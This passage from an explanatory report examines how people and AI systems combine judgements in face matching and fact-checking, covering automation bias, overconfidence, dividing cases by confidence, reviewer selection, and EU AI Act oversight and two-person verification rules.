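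The figures in the last row are probably too high, because the researchers used the same answers to decide whom to include and to score the result. A fairer test would choose people on one set of faces and score them on another. The 20-pair test is also coarse, because its 12 matching and 8 non-matching pairs allow only 96 comparisons. The machine's 0.958 corresponds to getting 92 of them right. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes the 2018 combination of one examiner and an algorithm as perfectly accurate, but a perfect score on 20 pairs is weak evidence that errors would be rare elsewhere.

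Averaging can improve sensitivity, which lets an agency set its cut-off so that both errors become rarer, whereas a "match" label mainly makes people more willing to answer "same". But the software in these tests dates from 2015 and 2017. Current software makes so few errors on good photographs that averaging in most people's judgements would not improve its results. Averaging is more promising for poor images, if the software makes many errors on them and the reviewer is skilled.

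How people use the rating scale also affects the result when their ratings are averaged with a machine's. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole scale from −3 ("different") to +3 ("same"), while super-recognisers' ratings clustered towards high confidence. Suppose the machine correctly rates a non-matching pair −2. An examiner who wrongly rates it +1 brings the average to −0.5, which still means "different", but a super-recogniser who wrongly rates it +3 brings the average to +0.5, which means "same". An agency that combines ratings would need to check whether each person's extreme ratings are accurate enough to justify their effect on the average.

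With a simple average, the reviewer also cannot overrule the software based on a single decisive detail, such as a mole that appears in only one photograph.

### Letting the system decide the clear cases

Another remedy is to let software decide the cases in which its confidence score is high and leave the uncertain ones to people. Passport gates already do something like this when they admit travellers with high similarity scores and send the others to an officer.

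In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested several ways of dividing work between people and an AI. Participants recruited online in the United States judged whether statements derived from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was among the best models when the experiment ran in 2024 and had no internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 70 per cent of the statements it rated 70 per cent likely to be true were true. The researchers explained this to the participants and checked that they understood.

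In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers used the results to predict which division of work would be best, then tested five arrangements on about 2,000 other people.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
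| AI alone (for comparison) | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

As in face matching, people who saw the AI's answer every time did better than people working alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than either. In this arrangement, the AI decided whenever its probability was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, and people decided the rest, a little under half of the statements. Showing people the AI's probability on those statements made almost no difference, since probabilities in that middle range gave them little information.

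The advantage came from stopping people from overruling the AI when it was probably right. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50 per cent likely to be true. This seems to have only modestly reduced the quality of their own evidence.

People can contribute less when the AI is better. Agarwal and his co-authors calculated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would get 86.4 per cent of statements right alone, using web search. Accuracy would rise to 86.7 per cent if people decided the 13.9 per cent of statements on which the AI was least certain, but would fall to 83.0 per cent if people made every decision after seeing the AI's probability. These predictions assume that people would respond to a better AI's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

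The fact-checkers could look up information that GPT-4o couldn't, so they had separate evidence about the statements it had trouble with. But a border officer matching faces sees the same two photographs as the software, and if the pictures are blurred, both may do no better than chance.

Still, Carragher and Hancock's results suggest that sending people only the cases in which the system is unsure could work for faces. In one group, the system was wrong on two of 84 pairs, and those two had the scores closest to its threshold. People who judged every pair while seeing the system's labels and scores got 86.6 per cent right. If the system had decided the other 82 pairs and a person had guessed on those two, they would have got about 99 per cent right. This is a favourable case, because the researchers had chosen which answers to reverse and what scores to show with them. Kokje and colleagues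 found a similar but weaker pattern in a real program's mistakes, and they recommend this approach.

Dividing cases in this way eliminates algorithm aversion where the software decides, but it also means that no person can catch the software's high-confidence errors. The match between Shaun Thompson and his brother might have been such an error. The fact-checking experiment also treated all errors as equally bad. If stopping a stranger is nine times as bad as missing a wanted person, the software's estimated probability that a match is correct should be above 90 per cent before police act on the match alone.

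### Do people distrust the AI or overrate themselves?

Fact-checkers who ignored good advice may have underrated the AI or overrated their own evidence. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues first used the answers people gave without the AI's probability to estimate how strong their own evidence was. They then compared how people combined that evidence with the AI's probability and how an ideal decision-maker would have combined them.

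They concluded that overconfidence was the main problem. People reacted too strongly to their own evidence but gave the AI nearly the right weight. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. People's most certain answers also showed overconfidence. In the first stage, 29 per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true.

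A simple model shows how this works. Turn each probability into odds, raise the odds to a power that represents the weight a person gives that evidence, and multiply:

final odds = (odds from own evidence)^a × (odds from the AI)^b

If the two pieces of evidence are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the right weights are a = 1 and b = 1. Suppose a person's own evidence suggests a 70 per cent chance that a statement is true, while the AI's estimate is 25 per cent. The odds that it is true are then 7 to 3 and 1 to 3. Multiplying them gives 7 to 9, or a probability of 44 per cent, so the person should answer "false".

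| | Weight on own evidence | Weight on the AI | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62% |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 | 61% |

The radiologists' weights come from the 2023 X-ray experiment, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on. In this example, both groups would wrongly overrule the AI. The fact-checkers would do so because they rate their own evidence too highly, and the radiologists because they largely disregard the AI, though they give their own reading roughly the right weight. Agarwal and his co-authors suggest that professionals may know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

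Evidence of the software's accuracy might help the radiologists, but it would do little for people who already give the software about the right weight. Those people need to learn how often their own confident answers are wrong. They may learn this too slowly from feedback alone, because the fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement and were still overconfident overall.

Nobody has yet separated the two causes in this way for face matching. The confident mistakes in Hua's experiment look like overconfidence, but participants in the trust experiment underestimated how well they had done alone. The analysis of the fact-checkers also depends on assumptions about how people combine evidence, and the researchers had not preregistered it.

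### Explanations and displays of confidence

The experiments described earlier give little sign that explanations help people judge whether to believe a particular piece of advice. Explanations made Benk and Miller's participants lean further towards one answer without reliably improving their sensitivity, and they did not make participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* any better at overriding wrong advice. Dzindolet's students relied on an aid more once they knew why it might err, even when they should not have. An explanation can therefore reduce algorithm aversion while increasing automation bias.

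Displaying the system's confidence has a better rationale, because it separates borderline answers from clear ones. In the low-prevalence experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw similarity scores were less inclined to call everything a match than people who saw only yes-or-no answers. But similarity ratings helped Kokje's participants only when the advice was right. The display may not need to be detailed, since fact-checkers did as well with three levels of probability as with the exact figure.

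The fact-checkers' figures were true probabilities, which similarity scores are not. A score is difficult to turn into a probability because the probability depends on how many wanted people pass the camera, which differed greatly between Croydon and the railway trial. An agency would have to recalculate the probabilities for each place and keep checking them.

### Training that includes the aid's mistakes

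Showing people an aid's mistakes during training is meant to keep them checking its output, but there is little evidence from identification tasks that it works. In Fysh and Bindemann's study, students who saw errors from the start followed wrong labels somewhat less often than students who first had a long run without errors, but the difference was not reliable, and the students who saw errors early still rejected many correct labels. Dietvorst's participants were also less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes.

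Showing people mistakes without context may just make them warier of everything. Training would have a better chance of reducing both errors if it taught people which cases cause mistakes, such as siblings, old photographs and scores near the threshold, and showed them correct matches that look wrong. To test this, researchers would have to train one group and not another, then measure both errors on new faces, which the West Point comparison did not do.

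### Choosing reviewers by tested skill

Choosing better reviewers is the simplest way to reduce both kinds of error, because people who see the difference between two faces more clearly make fewer mistakes of either kind. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared seven super-recognisers with students and forensic examiners on two tests modelled on professional work. Twenty-six examiners had taken the first test and eight had taken the second.

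| | Super-recognisers | Forensic examiners | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two images show the same person | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| Searching a list of candidates for an applicant | 76% | 69% | 46% |

The super-recognisers clearly beat the students, but their lead over the examiners could be due to chance. The second test is modelled on the passport-office task in which review staff had scored no better than untrained people. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports that police officers chosen as super-recognisers also did well on hard tests that used lookalikes picked by face-recognition software.

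None of these scores measures how people respond to a label. A reviewer who is right 97 per cent of the time should usually keep their first answer when a system that is right 95 per cent of the time disagrees, but the professionals in Ng's study were about as sensitive to wrong labels as the novices were. An agency could test candidates with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, and choose those who make few errors of either kind.

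### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include remote biometric identification. The Act's article on human oversight, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

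The article does not mention the opposite error, although understanding a system's strengths could help people accept good advice. Awareness may also not be enough to prevent errors, since wrong labels misled students in Fysh and Bindemann's study even when they were told to ignore the labels.

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a warning and a stop button exist, but not that people use them well. A more direct test would give overseers a mix of right and wrong outputs and count both kinds of error.

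The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as those at passport gates, because the definition in the European Commission's *Recital 17* concerns identifying people against a database without their active involvement.

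The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because lawmakers can use it to exempt police and border agencies, which are among the most likely users.

The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for this group of high-risk systems. The requirements were delayed partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

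### Is the second person an independent check?

The Act requires the two people to verify a match "separately", but the second could still know the first one's answer. *Recital 73*, which explains the rule, allows the system's operator to be one of the two and suggests that automatic logs of the separate verifications could be enough. Nobody could tell from a log with two confirmations whether the second reviewer studied the faces or copied a colleague.

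A reviewer who sees the first answer is unlikely to be fully independent. Howard and his co-authors found that labels attributed to a person influenced volunteers about as much as labels attributed to a computer. In London, street officers who received alerts as a second check never turned down a stop that the control room wanted. Hiding the first answer removes that influence, but the software's "match" label can still mislead both reviewers if they both see it.

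Even two reviewers who work alone tend to find the same lookalikes difficult. Suppose each accepts 21 per cent of false matches, as reviewers did in the strictest band of Edakoth's experiment. If their errors were unrelated, 4.4 per cent of false matches would get past both. But if each accepted 2 per cent of an easy half and 40 per cent of a hard half, 8 per cent would get past both. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, the figure would stay at 21 per cent.

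Requiring two confirmations makes the system as a whole less likely to accept a match, which reduces automation bias but means that people reject more correct matches. Edakoth's reviewers accepted 67 per cent of matching pairs, so two of them with unrelated errors would both accept only 45 per cent.

Averaging two people's separate ratings makes better use of the second person. On the 20-pair test, people working alone had a mean score of 0.796, while the averaged ratings of random pairs scored 0.874. Averaging improved the ability to tell faces apart, so it could reduce both kinds of error. An agency could record both ratings before either reviewer sees the other's, and ask for a third opinion when the ratings differ widely.

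### Treating a match only as a lead

Many police rules limit what officers may do after a match instead of improving the match. In a recital to the AI Act, EU lawmakers wrote that no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person should rest solely on the output of remote biometric identification. Detroit's police department accepted a similar limit in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom it had wrongfully arrested after a false match. Its officers may not arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because a witness picked that person from a photo line-up held directly after the search.

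The rule about line-ups matters because extra evidence helps only if it doesn't depend on the resemblance that produced the match. Suppose a face search returns the offender and ten lookalikes. A phone record that would fit only one innocent person in 100 would leave an average of 0.1 lookalikes under suspicion. A witness who finds all eleven faces equally familiar would rule out none of them.

A lead-only rule reduces the harm from a wrong match but doesn't make officers better at recognising one. Police may also have to let a correct match go if they can't find other evidence. The rule does little about the stop itself, because an officer who asks a passer-by for identification has already acted on the alert.

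### Military commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it commit to training the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding.

Kahn and colleagues likewise recommend training, along with better design and procedures. The content of the training matters more than whether it takes place. Patriot crews had practised extensively, but their drills taught them to react quickly and trust the system. A crew that practises only with false alarms could instead learn to dismiss a correct identification, as the Vincennes crew may have done. Exercises would need to include both correct and incorrect identifications by the system, and instructors would need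 to score both accepting an incorrect one and rejecting a correct one as errors.
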